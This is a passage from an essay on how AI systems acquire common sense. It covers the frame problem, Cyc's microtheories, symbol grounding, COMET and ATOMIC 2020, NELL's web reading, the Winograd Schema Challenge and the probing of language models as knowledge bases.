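A program could also avoid step 3 by recognizing situations without explicit rules, for instance with a trained neural network. This would stop the regress, but it would be a serious problem for Lenat and Feigenbaum's view, because the explicit knowledge would then depend on something else to make it usable.

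### The frame problem

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower difficulty called the frame problem. Suppose a program has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. A red object is in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden.

A person would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden, but the program can derive only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes moving an object from changing its colour. Somebody could add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour, but nearly every combination of an action and a property would need a similar rule. With 100 actions and 500 properties, that means almost 50,000 rules about what actions don't change.

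The obvious remedy is a default rule that everything stays the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule, because new information never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore had to develop new logics, and some early ones gave strange results. In a famous test case from 1987, somebody loads a gun, waits and then shoots a man. These logics allowed both the expected story, in which the man dies, and one in which the gun unloads itself during the wait and he survives. Each story contained one exception to the default, so the logics gave no basis for choosing between them. Later logics handled such cases, and the encyclopedia describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

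Philosophers, notably Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor, saw a wider problem behind the technical one. A robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard has to update its record of where the cup is, but not its record of the room temperature. If there is a spoon in the cup, the robot has to update the spoon's location too. A robot with as much knowledge as a person could not check every stored fact each time it moved its arm. Most programs therefore update only the facts that an action directly concerns, so the robot could easily lose track of the spoon.

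Which facts are relevant to the robot depends on what it is doing. It matters that the cup is now ready to fill if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf under the cup is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. Fodor argued that anything a robot knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else, so nobody can decide in advance which facts it should consider. Fast searching doesn't solve this, because although a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, somebody must first realize that those are what matter.

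Fodor assumes that the robot stores its beliefs as something like sentences, that anything might be relevant, and that the robot needs to get relevance right. The last assumption is doubtful, because people forget about the spoon too, and a robot that made about as many mistakes as people do would be good enough. Fodor replied that this doesn't explain how people decide when to stop thinking. That is a fair reply, because anyone building the robot has to give it some way of deciding. The first assumption is easier to drop now than it was in the 1980s, since language models don't store their knowledge as sentences, though some philosophers think the problem arises for neural networks too.

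### Smith's reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum

When Lenat and Feigenbaum published the expanded version of their paper in 1991, the journal printed a long reply by Brian Cantwell Smith, "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia". Smith agreed that intelligence needs a lot of knowledge. But he objected that they had jumped from very broad claims about intelligence to details of how to store facts in a computer, without a theory of what lies between. He said they had not explained what makes a stored symbol mean something, or how its meaning depends on its use.

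Smith started from the premise that what a statement means depends on who uses it, when and why. For example, "The meeting starts in five minutes" is helpful to someone in the building at the right time but useless in an encyclopedia. He also held that an intelligent system has to take part in the world it reasons about. An encyclopedia doesn't have to because its readers do, but Cyc was supposed to interpret its contents itself.

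Lenat and Feigenbaum could accept the first premise and reply that a statement can include its own circumstances, such as a date, a place and a speaker. Cycorp says that each of Cyc's assertions, unlike an English sentence, has a single intended meaning and makes its context explicit. This reply works only if someone can list all the circumstances that matter, which leads back to Dreyfus's regress. Lenat and Feigenbaum could also dispute the second premise, since a program that answers questions and sees how people respond takes part in the world to some extent.

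Smith ended by suggesting that people forget about intelligence and instead use Cyc to organize an enormous hypertext library, as a much better version of the Dewey Decimal System. This was a good prediction of where large stores of facts would succeed, although Google's graph, not Cyc, ended up helping people search the web.

### Symbol grounding

In "The Symbol Grounding Problem" (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks us to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese symbols. A knowledge graph seems to have the same problem. It can connect "zebra" to "horse" and "stripes", but these are also just nodes connected to other nodes.

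Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. A system would first learn to recognize horses and stripes from what it sees, perhaps with a neural network. If somebody then told it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. Explicit statements are still useful on this account, but they depend on an ability to recognize things that doesn't consist of statements.

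The argument has three premises:

- Relations between symbols are not enough to connect them to the world.
- For a system to understand its symbols, they must mean something to the system itself, not just to its users.
- Only senses, and perhaps a body, can supply that meaning.

A critic of the first premise can point out that a large network of relations rules out most wrong interpretations. If a graph records that zebras eat grass, have four legs and live in Africa, "zebra" can't mean a kind of bicycle. The second premise matters much less to someone who judges understanding by performance, and who would therefore ask which tasks an ungrounded system would fail.

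Lenat rejected the third premise. He cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind and could not use her hands to read Braille. She had learned about the world mostly from books read to her, and she plainly had common sense. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings and a body with an inside and an outside, which other people could move around. Her case is good evidence that common sense doesn't require sight or skilled hands, but it can't show what someone with no body would understand.

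### McCarthy's formal contexts

McCarthy accepted that context was a serious problem and tried to solve it within logic. In his unfinished draft *Reifying Context* (1988), he conceded that no way of expressing facts can be completely general, because a context always involves assumptions that someone might later need to drop. He proposed treating contexts as things that a program can reason about, as it does about people and places.

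The basic formula in McCarthy's *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) is ist(*c*, *p*), which means that statement *p* is true in context *c*. For example:

- ist(Sherlock Holmes stories, "Holmes is a detective")
- ist(US legal history, "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A program can enter a context, reason with the simple statements that hold there, and bring the result back out. McCarthy illustrates this with toy blocks. One context contains the rule that if a block is on another block, it is also above it. This rule doesn't mention time. Suppose the program knows that block A was on block B at noon:

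1. It enters a context for the situation at noon, where it can drop the time and say simply that A is on B.
2. It imports the rule about blocks and concludes that A is above B.
3. It leaves the context and restores the time, so its conclusion is that A was above B at noon.

McCarthy used the term "lifting rules" for rules that carry statements from one context to another. With them, nobody has to rewrite the rule about blocks for a world in which blocks move. McCarthy also had more practical uses in mind, such as reconciling databases. The US Air Force and General Electric might list different prices for the same jet engine because they make different assumptions about spare parts, and lifting rules could account for the difference.

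Dreyfus's regress reappears here, since every statement about a context is made in some wider context. McCarthy agreed that this regress is infinite but thought it harmless, presumably because a program can stay in one context until it needs a wider one. For example, a program can assume gravity when it uses words like "on" and "above", and drop that assumption when it has to plan a space flight.

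But McCarthy wrote that when and how a program should step outside its current context was "entirely an open subject". This largely concedes Dreyfus's point, because the formulas can represent a change of context, but something else has to detect that a change is needed.

Graeme Hirst, a specialist in language processing, raised a different objection in *Context as a Spurious Concept* (1997). He criticized McCarthy and Saša Buvač for leaving context undefined and assuming that one formal treatment could serve many different tasks. He thought a theory of context in language has to take account of what is special about language. McCarthy was relaxed about definitions. He expected researchers to find several notions of context useful, and doubted that studying the concept would produce a single answer.

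### Cyc's twelve dimensions of context

Cyc put McCarthy's idea into practice with its microtheories, groups of statements that share assumptions. Lenat (1998) admits in *The Dimensions of Context-Space* that the first version, from 1989 to 1991, was inadequate. Moving statements between microtheories took so much computation that Cyc's builders allowed it only in trivial cases. As a result, if one microtheory contained "if P then Q" and another contained P, Cyc might fail to conclude Q when asked about it in a third. The builders also found it hard to decide which microtheory a statement belonged in or a question came from.

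Lenat's solution was to describe contexts by their position along twelve dimensions. These include a particular time, a type of time, a particular place, a type of place, culture, topic, level of detail, and whether a statement expresses something like a belief or a wish. For instance, "Ronald Reagan is president" is true in a region that covers the United States from 1981 to 1989. Lenat hoped this would make it easier to move statements between contexts and to decide where each one belonged.

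Lenat illustrated how much people rely on context with the sentence "Fred told the waiter he wanted some chips." A reader assumes that Fred is a customer in a restaurant, that he wants potato chips and not wood chips, and that he expects the waiter to bring them within a few minutes. Lenat listed about twenty such assumptions, including that the waiter is old enough to have a job and that potato chips have been invented.

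According to Lenat, people can be this brief because they share seven kinds of context. His twelve dimensions mainly deal with two of them, general knowledge of the world and common-sense rules of thumb. He left the other five for a separate theory of conversation. They include what the speakers have just said, what they know about each other, and the situation they are in. Dreyfus thought people could use their knowledge only because they grasped their situation, so the twelve dimensions could succeed completely without answering his objection.

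Microtheories could also bring back the brittleness that Cyc was meant to overcome. Yuret (1997), in *Microtheories*, pointed out that each one might have the same faults as an expert system, and asked how Cyc would know which to use for a given question. People seem to find the relevant knowledge without effort. Yuret observes that someone working on a physics problem doesn't have to search through memories of their mother's face or the names of football players.

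*Usability of upper level ontologies* (Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran, 2010), a later study of ResearchCyc, reported that choosing the right microtheory for a statement could easily take several minutes, even for a trained person who knew Cyc's ontology well. By then there were more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. At three minutes per statement, placing a million statements would take about 25 person-years.

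Some of this difficulty came from untidy organization. ResearchCyc listed every microtheory directly under the most general one, even if it also belonged many levels further down, which made the real structure hard to see. Better software could have helped, and a program would search the hierarchy faster than a person, so the finding doesn't prove that Dreyfus's regress is unavoidable. But although Cyc's builders had made contexts explicit, they hadn't automated the judgement of which one applies. Lenat had hoped in 1998 that the twelve dimensions would make this choice easier, and twelve years later it was still slow, skilled work.

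### From ConceptNet and ATOMIC to COMET

Other researchers built simpler common-sense graphs, of which ConceptNet and ATOMIC are the best known. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) compared the two and then merged parts of them into a new graph.

ConceptNet combines contributions from volunteers with existing resources, including dictionaries and OpenCyc. It has 3.4 million English triples with 36 kinds of relation, but about 90% of them only put things into categories or relate words to one another, as in (mango, is a, fruit). Paid workers wrote ATOMIC's 880,000 triples, which are mostly about how people behave. For example, if X gets X's car repaired, X probably intended to maintain the car. Its nodes are short phrases that describe events, unlike the nodes in a graph of named people and places.

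The new graph, ATOMIC 2020, contains 1.33 million triples with 23 kinds of relation. Some describe obstacles, such as X wanting to adopt a cat but being allergic to cats. Others describe uses for objects, including unusual uses such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat.

None of these graphs came close to covering everyday life. ATOMIC and ConceptNet had almost no triples in common, and even ATOMIC 2020, which borrowed from both, included less than half of the common-sense part of ConceptNet. This is partly because ATOMIC is about people and ConceptNet is mostly about objects, but if either graph were nearly complete, it should contain much of the other. Hwang and colleagues concluded that hand-built graphs would never cover every situation a program might meet.

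Antoine Bosselut and colleagues had already proposed a way around this in *COMET* (2019). They took a language model trained on ordinary text and trained it further on triples from a knowledge graph. The model learned to produce the third part of a triple, such as "have energy", from the first two, such as "take a nap" and "causes". A user can then enter any event, even one that isn't in the graph, and COMET will generate likely causes, effects or motives for it.

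### What the ATOMIC 2020 comparison found

Hwang and colleagues tested this on events and objects absent from the training triples. Each model completed 5,000 triples, and human raters judged whether the results were at least sometimes true. GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 are language models from OpenAI, and BART is a smaller one from Facebook.

| Model | Parameters | Help with the task | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
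| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | None, just an English prompt | 36.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | A few examples in the prompt | 73.0% |
| COMET (GPT-2 XL) | 1.5 billion | Training on ATOMIC 2020 | 72.5% |
| COMET (BART) | About 400 million | Training on ATOMIC 2020 | 84.5% |

Training on the graph nearly doubled GPT-2 XL's share of acceptable answers. This is the cleanest comparison, because the two versions of the model differ only in that training. The difference was largest for answers about what might prevent an event. Raters accepted 1.3% of these answers from GPT-2 XL without the training, compared with 85% from COMET based on BART.

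The quality of the graph mattered more than its size. Raters accepted only 42% of the entries in TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million triples that software had extracted from web text. After GPT-2 XL was trained on it, acceptance of the model's answers on the graph's test items fell slightly, from 28.7% to 26.9%.

Hwang and colleagues were cautious about concluding that COMET had learned common sense from the graph. The events in the test were not in the training triples, so COMET's knowledge of them must have come mainly from the ordinary text it was trained on earlier. They suggested that the graph may have taught the model an "interface", a way to express knowledge it already had. GPT-3's result supports this, since a few examples in a prompt can show a model what kind of answer to give but can't teach it much about the world. A score of 1.3% for obstacles also seems more likely to reflect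 a misunderstanding of the task than a complete lack of knowledge about obstacles.

### Building a graph for each question

Bosselut, Ronan Le Bras and Yejin Choi took the idea further in a 2021 paper on answering common-sense questions. Instead of looking up a situation in a stored graph, their system used COMET to generate a small new graph for each question. One of their examples is about Kai, who notices that things are getting out of control and manages to keep his temper. The system works as follows:

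1. COMET generates inferences about the situation, such as that Kai wants to avoid trouble and stays calm.
2. These become nodes, and COMET can generate further inferences from each of them.
3. The system scores each possible answer by how well it follows from the nodes, then picks the best.

This is a clever response to the problem of context because the graph contains only what the model identifies as relevant to Kai. People can also inspect its chain of inferences. On a test about social situations with three answers per question, the system got about half the questions right without being trained on them. It did better than comparable language models and random guessing, which would get a third right, but much worse than people, who got more than 80%.

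The models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, and the results come from a short period when language models contained a lot of knowledge but didn't reliably produce it on request. People can now describe Kai's situation to a chatbot in ordinary English and ask how he probably feels, and the chatbot can answer without COMET, ATOMIC or a special graph.

Language models can also supply the knowledge for a graph. In 2022 Peter West and colleagues, including several who had built ATOMIC 2020, used GPT-3 to write a new common-sense graph and a second model to filter out mistakes. They reported that the result was larger, more varied and more accurate than the graph people had written.

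Current models also choose what is relevant without a list of contexts. As a language model processes each word in a text, it calculates how much weight to give the other words. It learned to do this in training, without anyone writing rules for when a quarrel matters to a horse race. This is strong evidence against the idea that no computer program can judge relevance, but it supports Dreyfus's narrower claim that explicit rules are a poor way to judge it.

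Dreyfus's views on the body have held up less well. He recognized in the 1990s that neural networks might avoid the regress, but he expected that a network would generalize as we do only if it had needs and experiences much like ours. Language models have neither, and they still generalize well enough to discuss most everyday situations sensibly. A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models learned what is relevant from billions of pages written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but it would mean that a machine can get the benefit of a body from text.

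### Is a graph better as training material?

For situations that a graph doesn't contain, training clearly beats lookup, because there is nothing to look up. Hwang and colleagues designed their test around such situations, so lookup couldn't have won. They also didn't compare the two methods on the same task.

When the graph has an entry, that entry may be more reliable than a trained model's answer. Raters accepted 91.3% of a sample of ATOMIC 2020's triples, compared with 84.5% of the best COMET model's answers. The samples were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that training a model on the graph makes coverage much wider and accuracy slightly lower. This works well for common sense, where new situations come up constantly and a plausible answer is often enough, but not for facts such as someone's date of birth.

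The graph's advantage as training material also shrank quickly. GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, already matched the version of GPT-2 XL trained on the whole graph. If training on the graph mainly helped models express information they had already learned, it would add little to a model that can follow ordinary instructions.

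## Must a machine know the world before it can understand language?

Language models pick up common sense by reading, which Lenat had said a machine could not do. A program needs knowledge of the world to understand sentences, but the obvious way to give it that much knowledge is to let it read. It seems, then, that people must first write the knowledge down by hand, which was the main argument for building Cyc.

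### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, illustrated the problem with a story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing pen or a playpen. Readers choose the playpen without noticing the ambiguity, but a program translating into French has to choose between two different words. Lenat and Feigenbaum later used the same example of ambiguity.

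We can tell that a toy box in a pen is in a playpen because we know it wouldn't fit in a writing pen. Looking at the topic of the nearby words isn't enough. A program that links "inkstand" with writing would correctly translate "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, suggested in 1949 that a program could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, because they use knowledge that isn't in the text.

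Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine that knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on forever. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He advised letting machines produce rough translations and having people correct them.

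Pronouns cause the same difficulty. In 1972 the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave this example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that readers know a council's fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit, while the demonstrators' own fear rarely is. If the demonstrators advocate violence, though, that is a good reason to refuse.

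### Why Lenat rejected the "free lunch"

Lenat agreed with Bar-Hillel about the problem but thought people could write the encyclopedia. In a talk from the mid-1980s, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he described two "dreams" of avoiding the work. One was to feed books into a computer and have it understand them. He said researchers could supply all the facts a program needed for one short story and believe they had solved language understanding, but the next story would need an entirely new set. The other dream was machine learning, which he had tried with AM and EURISKO.

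Those programs had convinced Lenat that a machine that starts with little knowledge learns slowly. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he argued that this is because most learning happens at the edge of what we already know, often by analogy with something familiar. He saw two ways to get a program started. Researchers could reproduce everything evolution has built into a newborn, put the program in a suitable body and raise it for years. Or they could write down the tens of millions of things everybody knows, which was Cyc's approach.

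By 1995 Lenat was calling language understanding and machine learning "free-lunch tactics". He gave the example of a woman who pours water into a kettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has no single word for liquid water, so a translator has to know that the water was cold the first time and hot the second. Lenat claimed that statistics about which words occur together could not resolve such cases, but that anyone who already knew a few things about kettles could resolve them easily.

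Cycorp's staff added a further reason in *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006). Even a program that could read would not learn from books that people stay dead once they have died, because nobody bothers to write it. The full argument therefore runs as follows:

1. Interpreting ordinary sentences takes common sense.
2. A machine that knows very little cannot learn much.
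3. Texts leave common sense out, so a machine could not get it by reading anyway.
4. People must therefore enter it by hand before reading and learning can work.

The examples of the pen and the kettle support step 1 well, but steps 2 and 3 are weaker. Lenat based step 2 largely on programs that explored ideas on their own, such as EURISKO. Programs that learned from enormous amounts of text did not exist yet. Step 3 assumes that a machine can learn from a text only what the text states.

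### How Cyc processed English

Cyc's staff began working on English a few years into the project. Panton and colleagues report that by 2006 Cyc had a dictionary of more than 20,000 single-word forms, 40,000 phrases and 100,000 proper names, all linked to concepts in the knowledge base. For example, the program used the entry for "eat" to create an eating event, with the verb's subject as the eater and its object as the food.

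Cyc used these entries at several levels of depth, depending on how much speed and accuracy a task required:

- **Keywords:** The program matched words to concepts without analysing the sentence. If an article mentioned al-Qaeda, an embassy and a grenade, it could guess what sort of event the article was about.
- **Templates:** The program looked for a fixed phrase with blanks around it. In "A was involved in kidnapping B", it recorded A as the kidnapper and B as the victim.
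- **Full parsing:** The program worked out the grammar of the whole sentence and translated it into CycL. "Bill Clinton sleeps" became a statement that there is a sleeping event and that Bill Clinton is the one doing it.

The results sounded good at first. In 1994 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha reported that Cyc could handle the grammar of about 75% of the sentences in the news stories of a typical *USA Today*. If it knew all the proper names in a sentence, they said, it could usually translate the meaning too, about as well as Cyc's staff could. A program that could really do this should soon have been reading newspapers by itself.

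Panton and colleagues described a much more modest system twelve years later. It searched the web for specific facts that Cyc wanted to know, such as Lenat's occupation:

1. It turned the question into phrases with a blank, such as "Lenat is a ____".
2. It searched Google for these phrases and interpreted whatever filled the blank.
3. It checked the result against the knowledge base. A page calling Lenat "a prime example" of something might suggest that his occupation was "prime number", but Cyc knew that a number cannot be an occupation.
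4. It searched for the complete claim in other words. This got rid of the idea that Lenat had been a paramedic, which came from misreading a page about machine translation.

In early trials, human reviewers judged about half of the statements that survived these checks to be correct. In related tests, the figure was 50% to 70%, but the system found the fact it was looking for only 8% to 20% of the time. Panton and colleagues blamed this partly on the subjects being obscure and partly on the search method, which required exact matches.

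These figures probably overstate how well Cyc reads. The system chose short, simple sentences and skipped any page it could not interpret, so it would presumably have done worse on an ordinary newspaper article. Step 3 shows that common sense helps a machine read, as Lenat had predicted. But after people had spent more than twenty years entering common sense by hand, Cyc still could not read accurately enough to add facts without supervision.

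Cyc did slightly better at learning from facts it already had. Its staff used software to find patterns in the knowledge base and propose general rules, such as that a person asked to do a task on their main project will probably be assigned it. Reviewers accepted 7.5% of about 150 proposed rules immediately and another 35% after quick edits, but they threw away more than half. Producing rules this way was still about three times as fast as having a senior employee write them.

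### NELL, a program that read the web every day

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to do without the large hand-written store of knowledge. In January 2010 they started the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which was meant to run forever, collecting facts from the web each day and getting better at reading.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes how NELL worked. NELL started with an ontology of 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team an athlete plays for. People gave it 10 to 15 examples of each. It then searched 2 billion sentences from the web for phrases that often appeared around those examples. If the names of known cities often followed "mayor of", for example, it might treat other names after that phrase as possible cities. It then used the new cities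 to find more phrases, and those phrases to find more cities.

Other parts of the program looked for facts in lists and tables, studied the form of words, and learned rules from the facts NELL had already collected. One such rule was that an athlete probably plays in the league their team plays in. NELL accepted a candidate fact as a belief if one part of the program proposed it with very high confidence or if several parts proposed it. It also rejected some mistakes using the ontology, which did not allow anything to be both a city and a person.

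After 67 days, NELL had 242,453 beliefs. Only 5% were about relations, and the rest put something into a category. Human judges checked samples from three periods of the run:

| Period | Beliefs added | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 88,502 | 90% |
| Middle third | 77,835 | 71% |
| Last third | 76,116 | 57% |
| Whole run | 242,453 | 74% |

The decline was partly because NELL found the easiest facts first, but its early mistakes also led to new ones. It had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Web pages often contain the phrase "cookies are enabled in", referring to a browser, so NELL began to treat "enabled in" as evidence that something was a baked good. This led it to "persistent cookies", which are files that websites store on a computer. Another part of the program accepted the phrase because it ended in "cookies", so NELL classified persistent cookies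 as baked goods too.

This is Bar-Hillel's problem again, with "cookie" in place of "pen". NELL had no way to tell the two kinds apart, and this version never withdrew a belief it had accepted, so each mistake could lead to more.

Despite the decline, NELL eventually collected more than 80 million beliefs, with varying degrees of confidence. A slide by Tom Mitchell, one of its creators, titled "Improving Over Time," charts its reading skill from 2010 to 2017. The chart uses a different measure of accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with the 2010 figures. Still, NELL showed that a machine could learn a good deal from text without a large store of common sense, which counts against Lenat's step 2. However, it mostly learned which names belong in which categories, and someone had to choose the categories.

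### Learning language and facts together

Language models avoid the circle because they can learn about language and the world at the same time. A model starts with random weights, which contain no information about either. During training, it predicts a missing word in a piece of text, and a procedure then adjusts its weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. Training repeats these steps billions of times.

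In the sentence "The toddler threw her toys out of the ____", grammar suggests that the missing word is a noun. Knowing something about toddlers narrows it down to words like "pen", "cot" and "pram". A model that has learned only the grammar will guess badly, but it learns a little from the mistake about where toddlers are found, which makes the next sentence about toddlers slightly easier to predict. Since the same weights store what it learns about both language and the world, a crude grasp of language helps the model learn a few facts, and those facts improve its grasp of language.

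NELL also improved itself in small steps, but its steps were harder to undo than a language model's. It had to classify persistent cookies as baked goods or not, then build on the answer. A language model never makes such a classification in training, and later text can gradually weaken a bad association. It also represents a word differently depending on the context, so "cookies" near "browser" can be represented very differently from "cookies" near "oven".

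This also explains how a model can learn things that nobody writes down. Few books say that dead people stay dead. But after a character dies, the text mentions a funeral and a widow, uses the past tense, and doesn't include the character in the next day's events. A model that learns to predict such text has to pick up the pattern, even if no sentence states it. Lenat overlooked this in step 3 of his argument.

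In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2021), Yian Zhang, Alex Warstadt and colleagues compared similar language models trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. Models needed only about 10 million to 100 million words to learn most of the features of grammar and meaning that the researchers tested. They needed far more, often billions, to acquire enough common sense and other skills to do well on typical tests of language understanding.

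This is nearly the reverse of Lenat's order, in which common sense had to come first. But the models didn't necessarily understand language fully before they knew much about the world, because a model can recognize the grammar of "The box was in the pen" without knowing which kind of pen is meant. Bar-Hillel and Lenat were right that a reader needs to know about sizes, but wrong that a machine couldn't learn about them while learning to read.

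Weaver's idea of looking at the surrounding words has held up surprisingly well. Bar-Hillel objected that those words help only a reader who already has the relevant knowledge, but a language model gets that knowledge by training on other texts. However, GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words, thousands of times more than a child hears while growing up, and people had to write all of that text.

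### Language models and the Winograd test

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed using pairs of sentences like Winograd's to test understanding. The test became known as the Winograd Schema Challenge, and each pair is called a Winograd schema. The test-taker sees one sentence from each pair and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing gives the right answer half the time, while people should get nearly every question right.

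The pairs rule out many simple tricks. For example, a program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right about one sentence in a pair and wrong about the other. The test is also meant to exclude sentences with giveaways, such as "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

Scores stayed close to chance for years, then rose very quickly:

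| Date | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Entrants in a public contest | Not much better than chance |
| 2018 | First system to beat chance | 57.1% |
| May 2019 | Language model with extra training on similar questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a Facebook language model, with much more of this training | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without this training | 88.3% |

The 2018 figure comes from *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), and the other results up to 2019 are in the history by Kocijan and colleagues. OpenAI reported GPT-3's score.

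None of the language models in the table looked up facts in a hand-written knowledge base, although Lenat had often used such sentences as examples of what statistical systems could not do.

### Did the models find shortcuts?

Several people who had created or promoted the Winograd schema test, including Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, later decided that passing it did not show common sense. In a history of the test written with Kocijan, they say that solving the schemas is no substitute for common-sense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence".

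Others had warned about this from the beginning, which weakens any accusation that they changed their standard after the fact. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that a prize would attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the general problem of understanding. The questions were also harder to write than expected. Davis could produce only about three pairs an hour, and it was often unclear whether simple associations between words could solve a pair.

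Yanai Elazar and colleagues found evidence for this criticism in *Back to Square One* (2021). They tested popular models of the time without training them on similar questions, and gave credit only when a model answered both sentences in a pair correctly. The models did no better than guessing. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress had come from training on similar questions, which was unlikely to cover all the common sense the questions required.

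Another possibility is that the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI found that about 45% of the Winograd questions might overlap with the text GPT-3 was trained on. Without those questions, GPT-3's score fell by only 2.6%, so memorization probably explains little of the result.

Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a larger and harder test, WinoGrande, in 2019. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 questions, then used software to remove those that a simple program could answer using associations between words. People got 94% of the remaining test right, while the best model at the time got 79.1%. The same group's version of RoBERTa had scored 90.1% on the original test, so the lower score on WinoGrande suggests that shortcuts had inflated the earlier one by a fair amount.

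Models have since closed the gap. Google's ST-MoE-32B scored 96.1% on WinoGrande in 2022, above the human score, after training on the test's practice questions. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing just five examples. Developers now rarely report either test for their leading models, because the tests have almost nothing left to measure.

Today's chatbots can also explain their answers. Charles Ortiz and other researchers suggested in 2013 that the test should require this, to catch systems that got the right answer without common sense. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but a system that relied only on a trick for pronouns could not explain why a council would refuse demonstrators a permit and then discuss what the demonstrators might do next. The shortcut objection was a good one against the models of 2019, but it is a poor explanation of what models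 can do now.

### Liu's argument about translation into Cyc's logic

In his last paper, which he wrote with Marcus in 2023, Lenat hoped that language models could translate English into CycL for Cyc. Yuxi Liu, in the obituary for Cyc that Tsai quoted, argues that this hope conflicts with what Lenat had said for decades. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Translating from Japanese to English requires common sense, as the examples of the pen and the councilmen show.
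2. Suppose a program translates the Japanese into CycL first, then the CycL into English. The second stage needs almost no common sense, because CycL has already settled every ambiguity. Cyc could do this part with fixed rules by about 2000, although its English was wooden.
3. The first stage, from Japanese into CycL, must therefore take all the common sense.
4. According to Lenat, a neural network that starts without hand-written knowledge can't have common sense.
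5. Such a network should therefore fail at translating Japanese, or English, into CycL. Yet this is the job Lenat wanted it to do.

If anything, Step 3 understates the difficulty for Lenat. A translator between two ordinary languages can sometimes leave an ambiguity in place. For example, the councilmen sentence can be translated into many languages with a pronoun as unclear as "they". CycL doesn't allow this because the program has to record who feared violence, so translating into CycL can take more common sense than translating into English.

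Lenat's best reply would be to weaken step 4. He could say that a language model has patchy common sense, enough to produce a good draft in CycL but not enough to be trusted, and that Cyc would catch the mistakes. This is coherent, since a checker can be useful even if it knows less overall than the system it checks. Cyc did something similar in 2006, when it rejected "prime number" as an occupation.

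But this reply gives up the claim that hand-written common sense must come before language understanding. If a model can learn enough from raw text to turn most English sentences into logic, people did not need to write millions of statements before machines could read. The remaining reason to have a store like Cyc would be to improve the reliability of a machine that can already read.

Liu also suspects that much of what people say can't be translated into a logical language at all. The evidence for this is weaker. Liu found only four published examples of Cycorp translating English into CycL, all of them simple, but the company published very little about anything. A better comparison is the software company ABBYY, which spent more than $80 million on a translation system that used a universal language of concepts, and realized by the early 2010s that it could not compete with Google's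 statistical methods. This shows a logical intermediate language was a bad investment for translation, but ABBYY could have failed because the translator was too slow and expensive to build, even if the language could express everything it needed to.

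## Do language models already hold the knowledge that a graph would supply?

A model trained on text could learn many of the facts that people put into graphs. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) tested this by turning triples into sentences with a missing word. For example, (Dante, born in, Florence) became "Dante was born in ____". A model passed if it ranked "Florence" above every other word in a list of about 21,000.

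BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, performed best. It ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts from Wikidata. For comparison, a program that extracted triples from sentences likely to state the same facts scored 33.8% with generous help in matching names and 6.1% without it.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because always guessing the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22%. BERT-large got 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals, but only 24.3% on relations like "has diplomatic relations with", where both sides can have many partners. Petroni and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might only have learned which names occur together. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes a harder version of the test that put a misleading word in front of the sentence, as in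 "Talk? Birds can ____". As its subtitle, "Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly", suggests, such words could lead the models to wrong answers.

A language model may fail to produce a fact it holds if the test sentence is awkwardly worded, so Petroni and colleagues treated their scores as a minimum measure of what the model holds.

### Extracting a graph from a model

A test like this can find only the facts that somebody thought to ask about. Simon Razniewski's group in Dresden tried to get around this with GPTKB, a project that asks a language model to write out everything it can as triples. The method is simple:

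1. Ask the model for triples about one starting subject. The group chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer.
2. Ask the model which objects in those triples are named things, as opposed to dates or descriptions.
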